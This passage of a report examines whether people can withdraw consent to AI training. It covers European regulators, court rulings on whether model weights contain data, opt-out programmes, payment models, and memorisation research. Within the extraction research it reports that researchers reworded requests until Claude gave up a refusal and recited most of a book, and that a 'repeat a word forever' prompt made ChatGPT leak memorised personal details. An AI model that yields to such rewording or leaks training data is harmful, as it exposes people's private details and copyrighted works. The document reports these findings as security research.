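Regulators have achieved more by intervening before a company starts training. In June 2024 the Irish Data Protection Commission, which supervises many American technology companies because their European headquarters are in Dublin, persuaded Meta to pause its plan to train language models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta resumed in May 2025 with clearer notices, an easier way to object, and filters on its models' output. In August 2024 the Commission asked the Irish High Court to stop X from using European users' public posts to train the chatbot Grok. X agreed to stop permanently, and the case ended the following month.

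Two courts considered Meta's revised plan. In May 2025, a consumer organisation asked one of them, the appeals court in Cologne, to block it. The court let Meta go ahead and gave considerable weight to people's chance to refuse (Freshfields, 2025). Users could object easily or change who could see their posts, and the court thought six weeks after Meta's notice was long enough to decide.

An Amsterdam court reached a different result for one man in June 2025. Hogan Lovells' *User v. Meta Platforms* recounts that he refused to log in to Meta's service to use its objection form, because that would have meant accepting its terms. He objected by email instead and got an error message. The court barred Meta from using his data until a ruling in the main case, without deciding the underlying legal dispute over the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms. According to Hogan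 Lovells, it acted mainly because the data exchange would be irreversible, he had clearly objected, and Meta had promised to respect objections.

The Amsterdam judge treated an order as useful only before Meta used the data, and the Cologne court accepted a short objection period as an adequate safeguard. Both decisions help people who already know they want to refuse, but offer little to those who change their minds later, for whom withdrawal exists.

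Ireland's Data Protection Commission takes the same approach in its recent work. Its September 2026 report covers five years of voluntary discussions in which it tries to influence the design of companies' AI products before any processing begins. The report describes growth in these discussions, but they are separate from formal inquiries, so this is not growth in enforcement. On 4 December, the Commission announced in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) that several companies had dropped plans to train models on private messages that AI agents could read. It considers such training a breach of the GDPR, partly because the messages also belong to people who never chose to use the agent and probably don't know about it. The companies' commitments keep those messages out of future training, but the statement does not deal with data that models already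 contain.

Orders about weights may be lacking because few people can show that a model contains their data, companies often settle, and regulators can usually get faster results by stopping a plan than by challenging a finished product. Despite this, the EDPB and the CNIL both think that Article 17 can reach a model as well as its training files. But a company that refuses a well-founded request today faces little risk of being forced to retrain.

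### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The European Commission has proposed amending the GDPR through a package called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests to train AI. It would also redefine personal data so that information might count as personal for one company but not for another that cannot identify the person. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, gave a joint opinion (DLA Piper, *Innovation Law Insights*, 2026). The changes were still proposals in June 2026 (PPC Land).

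They would affect withdrawal in two ways. A company that holds only a model's weights and cannot identify anyone from them could argue that the weights are not personal data in its hands, and that Article 17 therefore does not apply to its copy. Companies would also have less reason to ask for consent, so fewer people would have consent to withdraw. The Commission's original text partly makes up for this with an unconditional right to object to AI training, which would be almost as strong as withdrawal. An objection made after training would still raise the problem the woman faces on day 400, because the company would already have the model.

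## Leaving the data out of the next model, or paying for it

A company that doesn't retrain its model whenever someone withdraws can still take cheaper steps. On day 400, the speech company deletes the woman's 200 recordings and her voiceprint, and leaves her out of every later training run. It keeps the current model but blocks clips that sound like her, and pays her if she is still worse off.

Leaving someone out of later training (prospective exclusion) takes little work. The company needs a list of accounts that have withdrawn, to check whenever it assembles training data. The next model also has to start from fresh weights, because if the company trains the old model further, the new version begins with weights that that person's recordings helped to set.

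Output suppression, which blocks some of what a model produces without changing its weights, is hard to do well. For a speech model, software would compare the voiceprint of each new clip with the woman's and withhold the clip if they were too similar. Suppose the model makes a million clips a month and 1,000 of them sound like her. A filter that catches 95% of those lets 50 through. If it also wrongly blocks 0.1% of the other clips, it withholds about 1,000 clips in other people's voices, more than the 950 it was right to block. Requiring a closer match would block fewer clips of other people but let more of hers through. Anyone who runs the published weights on their own computer can leave the filter out.

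### The argument that erasure does not require retraining

Divija Kota, a senior product manager at Microsoft, writes in *Why erasure requests don't require model retraining*, published by the International Association of Privacy Professionals, that privacy teams already do much of this. When someone asks for erasure, Kota says, these teams delete the source data everywhere and keep the person out of future training, fine-tuning and feedback data, but they do not retrain existing models.

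Kota argues that retraining would do little for one person's privacy, because that person's influence is spread across billions of weights. Kota adds that a company can guarantee and audit the data's exclusion from future models today, but considers machine unlearning, which tries to remove a record's influence from a finished model, too unreliable to rely on for compliance. The argument applies only if the training was lawful, the request comes from a single person, and tests show that the model is not memorising or leaking data. If any of these conditions fails, Kota would consider retraining at the next planned update.

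Kota admits that no enforcement case has tested this position. A company's lawyers, engineers, and privacy and product staff therefore all have to agree on it, or it "falls apart the first time someone pushes". Kota works for Microsoft, which builds AI models and would benefit if regulators accepted the argument.

The condition about memorisation matters most, because the GDPR requires the company to change the model only if it contains the woman's data. If it does, the GDPR has no exception to erasure after a withdrawal for data that had little influence on the model.

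The condition about a single person rules out few cases, because nearly every request comes from a single person. If 50 of the speech company's 5,000 or so speakers withdraw in a year and the company considers each request alone, it will never retrain, although together they supplied about 1% of the recordings. The French regulator's approach, in which a company retrains periodically for a batch of requests, avoids this.

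### What Anthropic and OpenAI promise their users

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, lets users keep their chats out of future training runs. Turning off the training setting excludes both new and previously stored chats, according to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, but the data stays in models already trained and in any training that has already started. CARTaGENE, the Canadian biobank, similarly leaves data in current studies when people withdraw.

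OpenAI's promise is less complete. Its *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that OpenAI does not train on a user's new conversations after they opt out, but does not mention existing models or earlier chats. *Data controls in ChatGPT* explains that opting out does not delete saved chats, so users who want them gone have to delete them separately.

Both companies make exceptions. Anthropic may still use chats that its safety systems flag, for example to improve its internal safety models. If a ChatGPT user who has opted out rates an answer with a thumbs up or down, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation. It may also train on sessions in Daybreak, a programme for sensitive cybersecurity work, whatever the user's setting.

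People whose details Anthropic collected from public websites have no such setting. Anthropic does not link these details to individuals, so it has limited ability to find a person's data when they ask for erasure. Someone who sees their details in one of Claude's answers can send Anthropic the prompt and a screenshot, and the company will consider the request. It might then block Claude from giving those details, but it does not promise to do so.

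### How BigCode handled programmers who opted out

BigCode has published more about its opt-outs than most AI developers. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and the software company ServiceNow led the project. In October 2022 BigCode released The Stack, a large collection of code that programmers had shared on GitHub. The project chose code under permissive licences, which let others reuse it with few conditions. But many programmers had picked those licences before recent advances in code-writing models, as Hughes, de Vries and colleagues acknowledge in *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (2023). BigCode therefore built a tool that let programmers check whether their code was in the dataset and ask for its removal.

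Only nine people asked BigCode to remove their code before the first cut-off, according to *SantaCoder* (2023), and the project removed 138 of their repositories (project folders) from version 1.1 of its dataset, The Stack. By the time the team prepared the data for its StarCoder model in 2023, 44 people had opted out. Before training the next generation of models, BigCode announced its plans on X and gave programmers until 20 November 2023 to object. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) reports that BigCode then removed 1,561 repositories, containing 22,066 files, that belonged to 91 users and organisations. The team had counted 654 million files when it scanned its data for malware, so the opt-outs removed only about one file in 30,000.

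The low numbers could mean that most programmers did not mind, or that few of them knew about the dataset. Hughes and colleagues held interviews and workshops with 50 people, none of whom wanted to opt out. But people who attend workshops on data rights are a poor guide to what programmers who have never heard of the dataset would want.

#### Old versions that stay in use

BigCode planned to update The Stack every three months, according to BigCode's *Datasets*. Version 1.2 left out the code of people who had opted out by 9 February 2023. The next version, 1.3, covers requests made before 29 July 2026, according to BigCode's *The Stack*. Someone who opted out just after the 2023 cut-off therefore waited more than three years for their code to be removed from the original dataset, although BigCode removed opted-out code from a second dataset in the meantime.

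Other developers kept training models on the old data. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a model whose training data included part of StarCoderData, a cleaned version of The Stack 1.2. A programmer who opted out in April 2023 could therefore have code in a model that came out three years later. Under BigCode's *Dataset Card for The Stack*, people who download the dataset agree to replace their copy when a newer version comes out. By May 2023 there had been 50,200 downloads, too many for BigCode to check.

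Opting out also has limits within a single version of the dataset. Permissive licences let anyone copy code into their own repositories, and those copies stay in the dataset when the original author opts out. Only the owner of a repository can have it removed. In *Opt out of HuggingFace's "The Stack"*, a contributor to NixOS, an open-source operating system, objects to being in the dataset but cannot opt out on behalf of the organisation that owns the repositories.

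In July 2026 Hugging Face released The Stack v3, whose full version covers 224 million repositories. Programmers can still opt out, and Hugging Face removes their code in later updates, according to *Fresh Data for Coding Models*. The dataset also keeps files in which the company's software found no licence. The people who wrote them may never have given anyone permission to reuse them, so for this code the chance to opt out takes the place of permission.

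Some of the people who withdrew their code from The Stack told BigCode that it was unfair to use it without paying them. Excluding the code from later versions does not compensate them for its use in models trained before they withdrew it.

### Permission or payment

In 1972 the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed distinguished two ways the law protects what people own. Under a property rule, nobody may take a thing unless its owner agrees to a price. Under a liability rule, someone may take it without asking but must pay a price that a court or another public body sets. A property rule normally protects a house, so a buyer has to persuade the owner to sell. When the government needs the land for a road, a liability rule applies, and the owner receives compensation but cannot refuse.

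Liability rules are useful when bargaining would fail. If each of the speech company's 5,000 or so speakers could force it to rebuild the model at a cost of €500,000, each could demand almost that much in return for not withdrawing, however little their recordings contributed. The company could never buy out all of them. Under a liability rule, a court sets the payment, so no speaker can hold out for more.

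A court setting the payment doesn't know how much the data matters to its owner. Payments based on an average will be too low for the people who care most, and they are probably the ones who withdraw.

Prospective exclusion with payment combines the two rules. The company needs the woman's agreement to use her recordings in a new model (a property rule), but it may keep the old model if it pays her (a liability rule). The appeals court in the *Rear Window* case similarly suggested giving the owner of the story money instead of banning the film. Calabresi and Melamed also considered the reverse, in which the person who wants an activity stopped has to compensate whoever is doing it, much as French authors have to pay to withdraw a work.

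### The $1.5 billion settlement with Anthropic

The largest payment so far by an AI company for using copyrighted works came from a lawsuit over piracy, not withdrawn consent. Anthropic had downloaded millions of books from two pirate collections, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, and three authors sued. In June 2025 a judge ruled that training AI models on books was fair use, an exception to US copyright, but left the pirated downloads for a trial, according to the *Notice of $1.5 Billion Proposed Class Action Settlement* from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. The parties settled before the trial, and Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín approved the settlement on 20 July 2026.

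#### Who was paid

*Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) covers 482,460 works, a small fraction of the roughly seven million that Anthropic downloaded. A book qualified only if it had an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent and its owner had registered it with the U.S. Copyright Office in time. Owners of other books get nothing from the settlement but can still sue.

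The Anthropic settlement pays the same amount for a bestseller as for an obscure monograph, about $3,000 per work before costs. This is four times the usual US legal minimum of $750 per infringed work, and far below the maximum of $150,000. By April 2026 owners had claimed 440,490 works, or 91.3% of those covered. After the judge cut the lawyers' fees to about $101.6 million, Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) put the payment at $3,127 per claimed work.

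Authors often receive only half of this, because a publisher that still holds the rights and also files a claim normally splits the money equally with the author. Bloomsbury has 14,087 titles on the list, so its half would come to about $21 million. Anthropic is paying in four instalments, the last in September 2027. By early September 2026, two groups of lawyers had appealed over fees, and an author had filed a notice of appeal that could delay payments.

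#### The files and the models

Anthropic must destroy the pirated files and any copies made from them, except those it has a legal duty to preserve. According to Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*, it must do so within 30 days after final judgment and certify the destruction in writing.

The settlement does not require Anthropic to delete any models. One objector asked for this, but the judge ruled that the request went beyond the settlement. Anthropic states that no part of either pirate collection was in the training data of any language model it has released commercially. If that is true, deleting those models would have removed nothing that came from the pirated files. The statement doesn't cover unreleased models.

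Authors in the Anthropic settlement gave up only claims about past copying. The Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) says they can still sue over what the models produce and over anything Anthropic did on or after 25 August 2025.

#### What it suggests about withdrawn consent

The settlement works mostly like a liability rule, because Anthropic took the books first and paid later. Lawyers negotiated the price and a judge approved it, so most authors had no say in the amount. They could reject it only by leaving the settlement, and the 350 valid requests to leave covered 1,802 works.

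The $3,000 per book reflects the risk that a jury would award much more for the piracy. It is not a price for training, which the judge had already held was fair use. The woman has no piracy claim, because the speech company had her permission, so she could expect far less for withdrawing it. The settlement is more useful as evidence that equal payments are practical on a large scale. The administrator contacted owners of 99.5% of the listed works, even though many of them had never dealt with Anthropic. The speech company should find its speakers more easily, since it already has an account for each of them.

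### What 0.02% measures

Suppose the speech company shares $500,000 a year among the people whose recordings trained its model. If it pays in proportion to the number of recordings, the woman, who contributed 200 of the million, gets 0.02%, or about $100 a year.

If the model cannot imitate her, this seems fair and perhaps generous, because the company gained almost nothing from her files in particular. Her files are valuable only in combination with other people's, which is a reason to share the money equally among people who contributed equally.

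Her share of the training data is a poor measure of her loss if the model can imitate her. If she earns $20,000 a year recording audiobooks and half her clients switch to the model's version of her voice, she loses $10,000 a year and receives $100. Another speaker with 200 recordings, whose voice nobody asks for, also receives $100 but loses nothing.

| Basis for payment | What she would receive or claim each year |
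|---|---|
| Share of the training recordings | $100 |
| What the company gained from her files alone | Almost nothing |
| Work she lost to the imitation | $10,000 |

The company could instead pay her a royalty on every clip in her voice. It can count those clips if it offers the voice by name. The royalty would match her loss more closely, but only if she is willing to let the company sell her voice. If she isn't, the company should block the voice and pay her only for the part of her contribution that listeners can't hear.

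### Objections and replies

Critics object that payment puts a price on a refusal. The woman may have withdrawn because she dreads hearing her voice in an advertisement for payday loans, and $100 a year doesn't prevent that. A company that can keep going for a small fee may also treat withdrawals as a minor business expense. The best reply is to let payment cover only the continued use of weights to which she made a tiny, inaudible contribution, and not clips in her voice or the use of her recordings in a new model. That still won't satisfy someone who wants no part in the product, because she is paid instead of being able to leave.

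Opting out also leaves the work to individuals. OpenAI turns training on by default for personal accounts and has separate settings for voice chats and its coding tool. Programmers have to know that The Stack exists before they can leave it. Defenders of opt-outs can reply that a company can store each valid request and apply it to future versions, as BigCode does. The burden is also lighter for someone like the woman, who knows which company has her recordings and can be found by her account number. The objection is stronger for people who never agreed, and some of the programmers who left The Stack wanted BigCode to ask before using their code.

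The last objection is that the next model may come too late. A customer that has built the speech model into its cars could keep using the old version for a decade, and an update to The Stack took more than three years to appear, though updates had been planned for every three months. The company could set a date for retiring the old model, such as day 730, and require its customers to switch by then.

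Such a date doesn't work for the weights the company published. The company can replace the file on its website, but it can't make people who downloaded the old one delete it, and it may not know who they are. Payment helps only a little, because the woman can receive a share of what the company earns but not of what strangers earn from their own copies.

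## Does a trained model still contain the data?

Under the GDPR, the speech company has to deal with its model only if the model contains the woman's data. Copyright owners also have a much stronger claim against a model that contains a copy of their work. Researchers test whether models contain their training data by trying to extract it. They have recovered whole novels from some models and almost nothing from others. Courts and regulators still disagree about such evidence, partly because they define "contain" differently.

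### How researchers measure memorisation

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of one) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one. Researchers can therefore measure memorisation without waiting for the model to reproduce a passage. They feed in the start of the passage and multiply together the probabilities the model gives to each token that actually follows. The result is the chance that the model would continue the passage word for word.

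If a model gives each correct word in a 50-word continuation a probability of 99%, its chance of reciting the passage perfectly is 0.99^50, or about 61%. If it gives each correct word 90%, the chance is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. A small drop in the probability of each word therefore makes a perfect recital much less likely.

If a model has even a 0.5% chance of reciting a 50-word passage exactly, that is strong evidence that it saw the passage in training. A model that had never seen it might give each correct word a 20% chance, which makes the chance of reciting the whole passage about 1 in 10^35. It is less clear whether the passage counts as memorised. A researcher who requires a recital to be more likely than not would say no, but someone who asked the model 1,000 times would almost certainly get the passage at least once.

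The method undercounts text that a reader would recognise, because it treats output that differs from the original by one comma as a failure. The researcher also needs the original text and the model's probabilities. Companies that sell access to closed models mostly keep these probabilities private, so researchers have to generate text from those models and compare it with the original.

### Whole books

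*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 3,000 experiments with 200 books and 14 models whose weights anyone can download. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, in whole or in part. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised some books entirely. Given only the first few words of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, it produced almost the whole book verbatim, and the method gave the same text every time.

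The study's first version, which covered fewer books, shows how uneven this is. For 42% of the same Harry Potter book, Llama 3.1 70B had a better than even chance of reproducing a given 50-token passage. The figure was 4.4% for Meta's first Llama model of similar size, and 0.13% for Llama 3.1 70B on *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta. Results for one book are therefore a poor guide to another, even in the same model.

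Commercial chatbots have safeguards against reciting books, which makes them harder to test. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues gave four of them the opening of a Harry Potter book and repeatedly asked them to continue. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 76.8% of the book nearly word for word, and xAI's Grok 3 produced 70.3%. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused at first, but it produced 95.8% after the researchers reworded the request until it complied. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 stopped after 4%.

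The researchers used different settings for each model, so these percentages can't be used to rank the four. The 4% also doesn't measure how much of the book GPT-4.1 retained. A model that refuses to continue may still have the rest of the book in its weights, because refusing doesn't remove memorised text.

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues extracted hundreds of verbatim passages of training data from OpenAI's GPT-2, including names, phone numbers and email addresses. In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It eventually began producing text from its training data instead, and they collected more than 10,000 examples for about $200. About 17% of the outputs they checked contained somebody's memorised personal details. OpenAI has since blocked that prompt.

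### What makes a model memorise

Repetition has the largest known effect. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) found in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* that models generate a passage that appears ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appears once. This probably explains much of the gap between the two novels, since people have copied and quoted Harry Potter all over the internet.

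*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022) compared models of different sizes trained on the same data and found that the larger ones memorised more. Longer prompts also brought out more of the memorised text. One model with six billion weights had memorised at least 1% of its training text.

Rare details are at risk for a different reason. A model can guess the end of "thank you for your" from general patterns, but it can only get a particular phone number right by memorising it. Carlini and Tramèr's group found that each of the personal details, chat logs and codes they highlighted appeared in only one document in GPT-2's training data, though some appeared more than once in that document.

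Fine-tuning raises the risk because it usually makes many passes over a small dataset. The first training run of the invented speech model uses the woman's recordings in at most 2% of its steps. If the company then fine-tuned the model on her 200 recordings alone, every step would use them. The EDPB considers a generative model fine-tuned on one person's recordings to mimic their voice to be clearly not anonymous.

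### Detecting that an item was in the training set

Membership inference, a weaker test, checks only whether a developer trained a model on a particular item. Models usually give higher probabilities to the words in text they were trained on than to those in other text. The tester measures the probabilities the model gives the item's words and compares them with those from similar models, some trained with the item and some without.

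Testing whether a text was in a model's training data can harm someone even if nobody recovers their data. Suppose a hospital trains a model on letters to patients at its HIV clinic. An insurer with a copy of one man's letter runs the test, finds that the model assigns the letter a much higher probability than other models do, and concludes that he was a patient there.

Membership inference, which tests whether a model was trained on a particular text, often performs poorly on large language models. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes and colleagues (2025) trained their own models so that they knew exactly what was in each training set. They then gave their best method pairs of texts, one that a model had trained on and one that it had not. In realistic settings, the method identified the training text less than 70% of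 the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Zhang, Das and colleagues argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) that a positive membership inference test is weak proof in court. To know how often the test gives false alarms, the tester would need the same model trained without the item, and nobody has one. Recovering a long passage word for word avoids this problem, because the model could not produce it by chance.

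The company's records already show that it used the woman's recordings, but she could use membership inference to look for traces of them in the model. If the test cannot tell her recordings from ones that weren't used in training, probably little of them remains, though a better test might still find something.

### One ordinary person's records

An ordinary person's records are much more like *Sandman Slim*, or something even more obscure, than like a Harry Potter book. They usually appear only once in a very large dataset, so probably nobody can recover a single letter, post or recording from the model.

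A model is more likely to retain details that repeat across a person's records than the contents of any one record. Someone's 500 emails in a training set may each be different, but if they all end with the same name, job title and phone number, each pass through the data includes that signature 500 times. The model trained on each of the woman's 200 recordings ten times, and so on her voice 2,000 times. It is therefore more likely to have retained how she sounds than the sentence or background noise in any one recording. Some speech models also store a separate list of numbers for each speaker they trained on, which works much like a voiceprint.

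A small risk for each person can be a near certainty for the group. Suppose the speech model has memorised one in every 10,000 of its million recordings, or about 100. If memorisation is random, the chance that at least one of the woman's 200 recordings is among them is about 2%. Hers have probably not been memorised, but up to 100 of the company's speakers are affected, and none of the speakers can tell whether they are among them without testing. The one-in-10,000 rate is an assumption. The best published tests concern text, and famous text in particular, so their percentages are not a reliable guide to a model of human voices.

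### Munich: the lyrics are in the model

GEMA, the German music rights society, tested ChatGPT on its members' songs and sued OpenAI over nine lyrics, including "Atemlos", a recent hit, and "Über den Wolken", a classic by Reinhard Mey. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) reports that prompts as simple as a request for the chorus of "Atemlos" returned the lyrics, sometimes exactly and sometimes slightly changed.

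Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* explains that the parties agreed OpenAI had trained on the lyrics but disagreed about whether this amounted to copying. The court ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were long and complex. It also rejected OpenAI's argument that GEMA had to identify where in the model each lyric was located.

German and EU law define reproduction broadly, as copying "in any form and by any means". According to Osborne Clarke, the court considered it enough that the weights encode the texts in a way that lets simple prompts bring them out largely unchanged. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT only strings together the most likely words and doesn't always give the same answer, but the court did not think this mattered.

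On 11 November 2025, the court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics of the nine songs, both in the model and in its answers, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. OpenAI also has to pay damages and disclose what it earned from the lyrics. OpenAI has to work out how to comply, which could mean changing the model's weights.

The same court extended its reasoning to music in its July 2026 ruling against Suno. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file. Both formats discard part of the original, but an MP3 of a song is still considered a copy of it. Suno argued that GEMA had provoked the outputs. Conventus Law reports that the court disagreed, finding that repeating an identical prompt does not steer a model towards a result and that one matching output per song was enough. It declined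 to appoint an expert because Suno had neither engaged with the research in evidence nor offered another explanation.

OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the Swiss law firm MME (2026). In the spring of 2026, Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* listed the case as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court.

#### Is a probability a copy?

Critics of the Munich ruling think it confuses a copy with the ability to make one. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* describes a trained model as a huge matrix of numbers that represents patterns in compressed statistical form and that nobody can open and read as a song. Wyczik, in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, objects that the court found infringement merely because a work could be reconstructed, even though the model contained no physical copy.

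The fact that nobody can read a model without software is a weak argument that it doesn't contain the data, since the same is true of an MP3 or a zip file. Wyczik's objection is stronger. A language model gives some tiny probability to every possible text, including songs that nobody has written yet, so the mere possibility that it could produce a lyric doesn't show that it contains that lyric.

The calculation at the start of this section can help decide whether a model contains a lyric. A model that recites a lyric three times in five contains it, while one that gives an unseen lyric a chance of 1 in 10^35 does not contain it in any useful sense. The model in GEMA's case contained the nine lyrics, because short, neutral prompts were enough to produce them. A lyric that comes out once in 200 attempts would be harder for a court to decide, and the Munich judges didn't have to rule on such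 a case.

### London: the weights store no pictures

A week before the first Munich ruling, the English High Court decided *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, which concerned the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its broad claim about training during the trial because it had no evidence that Stability AI had trained the model in the United Kingdom (Tobitt, 2025). That left a claim about bringing the finished model into the country. To succeed, according to the legal newsletter IRIS Merlin, Getty had to show that the model was an "article" and an "infringing copy", and that Stability AI knew or had reason to believe so.

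Justice Joanna Smith found that the model "does not store any of those Copyright Works" and that its weights are purely the product of patterns learned in training. She relied on expert evidence about the sizes of the training data and the model. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) puts the LAION-5B collection at about 220 terabytes and the model's weights at 3.44 gigabytes.

The images in LAION-5B take up about 64,000 times as much space as Stable Diffusion's weights. The dataset has more than five billion images, so there is less than one byte of weights per image. The model cannot hold them all, but it could hold a few. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Carlini, Hayes and colleagues took the captions of the 350,000 most repeated images in Stable Diffusion's training data and generated 500 pictures from each caption. They recovered 109 near copies,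 including a photograph of Ann Graham Lotz. At 50 kilobytes each, 109 pictures would fill about 0.2% of the weights.

The size argument therefore cannot show that a particular photograph is absent from the model. But a photographer chosen at random is very unlikely to find one of their own there, since the researchers looked for the images that should be easiest to find, those repeated in the training data, and still found only 109.

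#### Getty's appeal

Smith gave Getty permission to appeal, describing the issue in the High Court's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* as a "pure question of law" on which reasonable lawyers may differ. The Court of Appeal hearing is scheduled for November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

Getty argues that an "infringing copy" need not contain an actual copy. The British statute covers an imported article if making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright. Making Stable Diffusion involved copying Getty's photographs, so on this reading the model is an infringing copy even if its weights contain none of them. If the Court of Appeal agrees, what an imported model contains will no longer matter, and British copyright law will come closer to the FTC's practice of judging a model by how its developer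 got the data.

This argument would do little for someone who withdraws consent, because the company had permission when it made the model. The Munich approach offers her more. If the weights hold a copy of her recording, the company makes another copy each time it puts the model on a new server or sends it to a customer. After day 400 it would be making those copies without her permission, unless copyright law treats the permission as permanent.

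#### How far the two courts disagree

MediaLaws' *GEMA v OpenAI* warns against treating the GEMA and Getty rulings as straightforward opposites, because the evidence differed. GEMA showed the judges ChatGPT producing its lyrics, while Getty's case on the imported model did not depend on recovering photographs from it. Mondaq's *German and UK courts diverge on whether AI models infringe copyright* adds that German and British law have different concepts of reproduction.

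Smith's reasoning could lead to a different result on different facts. She drew on *Sony v. Ball*, an earlier case in which the court accepted that a memory chip is an infringing copy while it holds the data. If a claimant could make a model produce her own photograph from a simple prompt, she could fairly argue that the model's weights are like that chip.

The EU's highest court may not settle the matter soon. The Munich judges saw no need to refer their case to it, and pointed to a Hungarian dispute already before the court between the publisher Like Company and Google. In that case, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, recommended on 3 November 2026 that it decline to answer the questions about training. One reason, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), was that nothing showed that Google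 had trained its models on the publisher's articles. He added that EU law generally allows training under the exception for text and data mining. The court has yet to rule and need not follow his recommendation.

The Munich court ruled that OpenAI could not rely on that exception, but commentators disagree about how far the ruling goes. Meese reads the judgment as limiting the exception to the preparation of training data. Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025) reads it as extending the exception to training, unless the training leads to memorisation. On the second reading, whether the training was lawful depends on what the model retains, and a developer may not find that out until someone enters a prompt that makes the model reproduce the data.

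### Hamburg: a language model stores no personal data

Data protection regulators have also debated this question. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority published a discussion paper on large language models. According to G'sell's summary in *Statutory Obsolescence in the Age of Innovation* (2025), the authority argued that the tokens and numbers inside a trained model do not meaningfully correspond to information about identifiable people, so merely having the model is not processing personal data. In its view, users' inputs and the system's answers can still be personal data.

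Under the Hamburg view, someone who wants her data erased can make a claim about the system's answers but not about the weights. An operator that filters her details out of those answers has done what she can ask for, and a company that only stores the weights has no obligation to her for storing them.

Extraction studies have recovered real people's phone numbers from GPT-2, which would be impossible if its weights held only averages, like a shop's average sales. The idea that a model doesn't contain personal data is still a sensible one, because a token such as "Ann" or "berg" doesn't identify anyone, and the weights record how tokens relate to one another across billions of sentences.

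### The European board's anonymity test

Five months later, in Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB rejected the idea that all language models are anonymous and said regulators have to examine each one. It noted that information can relate to a person even when it is encoded in a way that hides the connection, and that training data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters.

Under the test in part 3.2 of the opinion, a model has to pass on two points to count as anonymous, taking into account every means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use:

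- The likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model must be insignificant.
- The likelihood that someone could get such data by querying the model, on purpose or by accident, must also be insignificant.

Both apply to "any data subject", so a low average risk is not enough. If the speech model had memorised 100 of a million recordings and someone could extract them, the company could not call the model anonymous, even though the other 99.99% were safe. The whole model would then fall under the GDPR, but that would not mean it contained the woman's own recordings, and her claim to erasure covers only her data.

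Whether a means is reasonably likely to be used depends on cost, time, available technology and who can reach the model. The EDPB accepts that a regulator may judge a model that only employees can use differently from one that is open to the public. Publishing the weights therefore makes the anonymity test harder to pass, because strangers can examine them directly and try as many prompts as they like without the company's filters. Filters may lower the risk from queries, but they don't prevent extraction directly from the weights.

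The company also has to prove its claim that the model contains no personal data. Regulators should look at where the data came from, whether the company removed personal details before training, whether it used methods that limit what a model can learn from any one record, and how it tested the model against attacks such as membership inference. A test that finds no leak shows only that the model resists the attacks tried. If the regulator can't confirm from the company's documents that its measures worked, the company may have broken the GDPR's accountability rule, even if the model contains no personal data.

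The EDPB's test for anonymity is stricter than the copyright test because it also covers membership inference. If a model revealed only that a man's letter was in the HIV clinic's training data, it would contain no copy of the letter, and a copyright court would have no objection. But under the EDPB's approach, the leak would count against anonymity because the insurer would learn something about an identifiable man.

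### Disagreements about facts and about the word

The courts and regulators are answering different questions, as the table shows.

| Who | When a model contains something | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Regional Court | Simple prompts bring the work out largely unchanged | Nine song lyrics are in the model |
| English High Court | The weights store the work | Getty's photographs are not in the model |
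| Hamburg authority | The model's numbers themselves correspond to information about a person | Language models hold no personal data |
| EDPB | Someone using reasonably likely means could get personal data out | It depends on the model |

One way to sort the disagreements is by whether they would remain if both sides had the same complete test results. The dispute between GEMA and OpenAI would. Both sides accepted that the lyrics were in the training data, and the judges had seen the model output them. The two sides disagreed about whether weights that reliably produce a lyric are a copy of it, and no further experiment would settle that.

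The Munich and London courts might disagree less if a British judge saw Stable Diffusion produce a Getty photograph. That would be a different case, though she might still hold that producing a picture on request is not storing it. Getty's argument on appeal would not change, because it is about the statute.

Hamburg and the EDPB mostly disagree about what "personal data" means. The EDPB's reading fits the GDPR better, because the regulation defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person, and its test is what people could realistically find out. If data counted as personal only when it looked like information about someone, a company could avoid the law by encrypting its customer file. Hamburg's view is still reasonable for the great majority of people, because a given model will reveal nothing it learned from their records.

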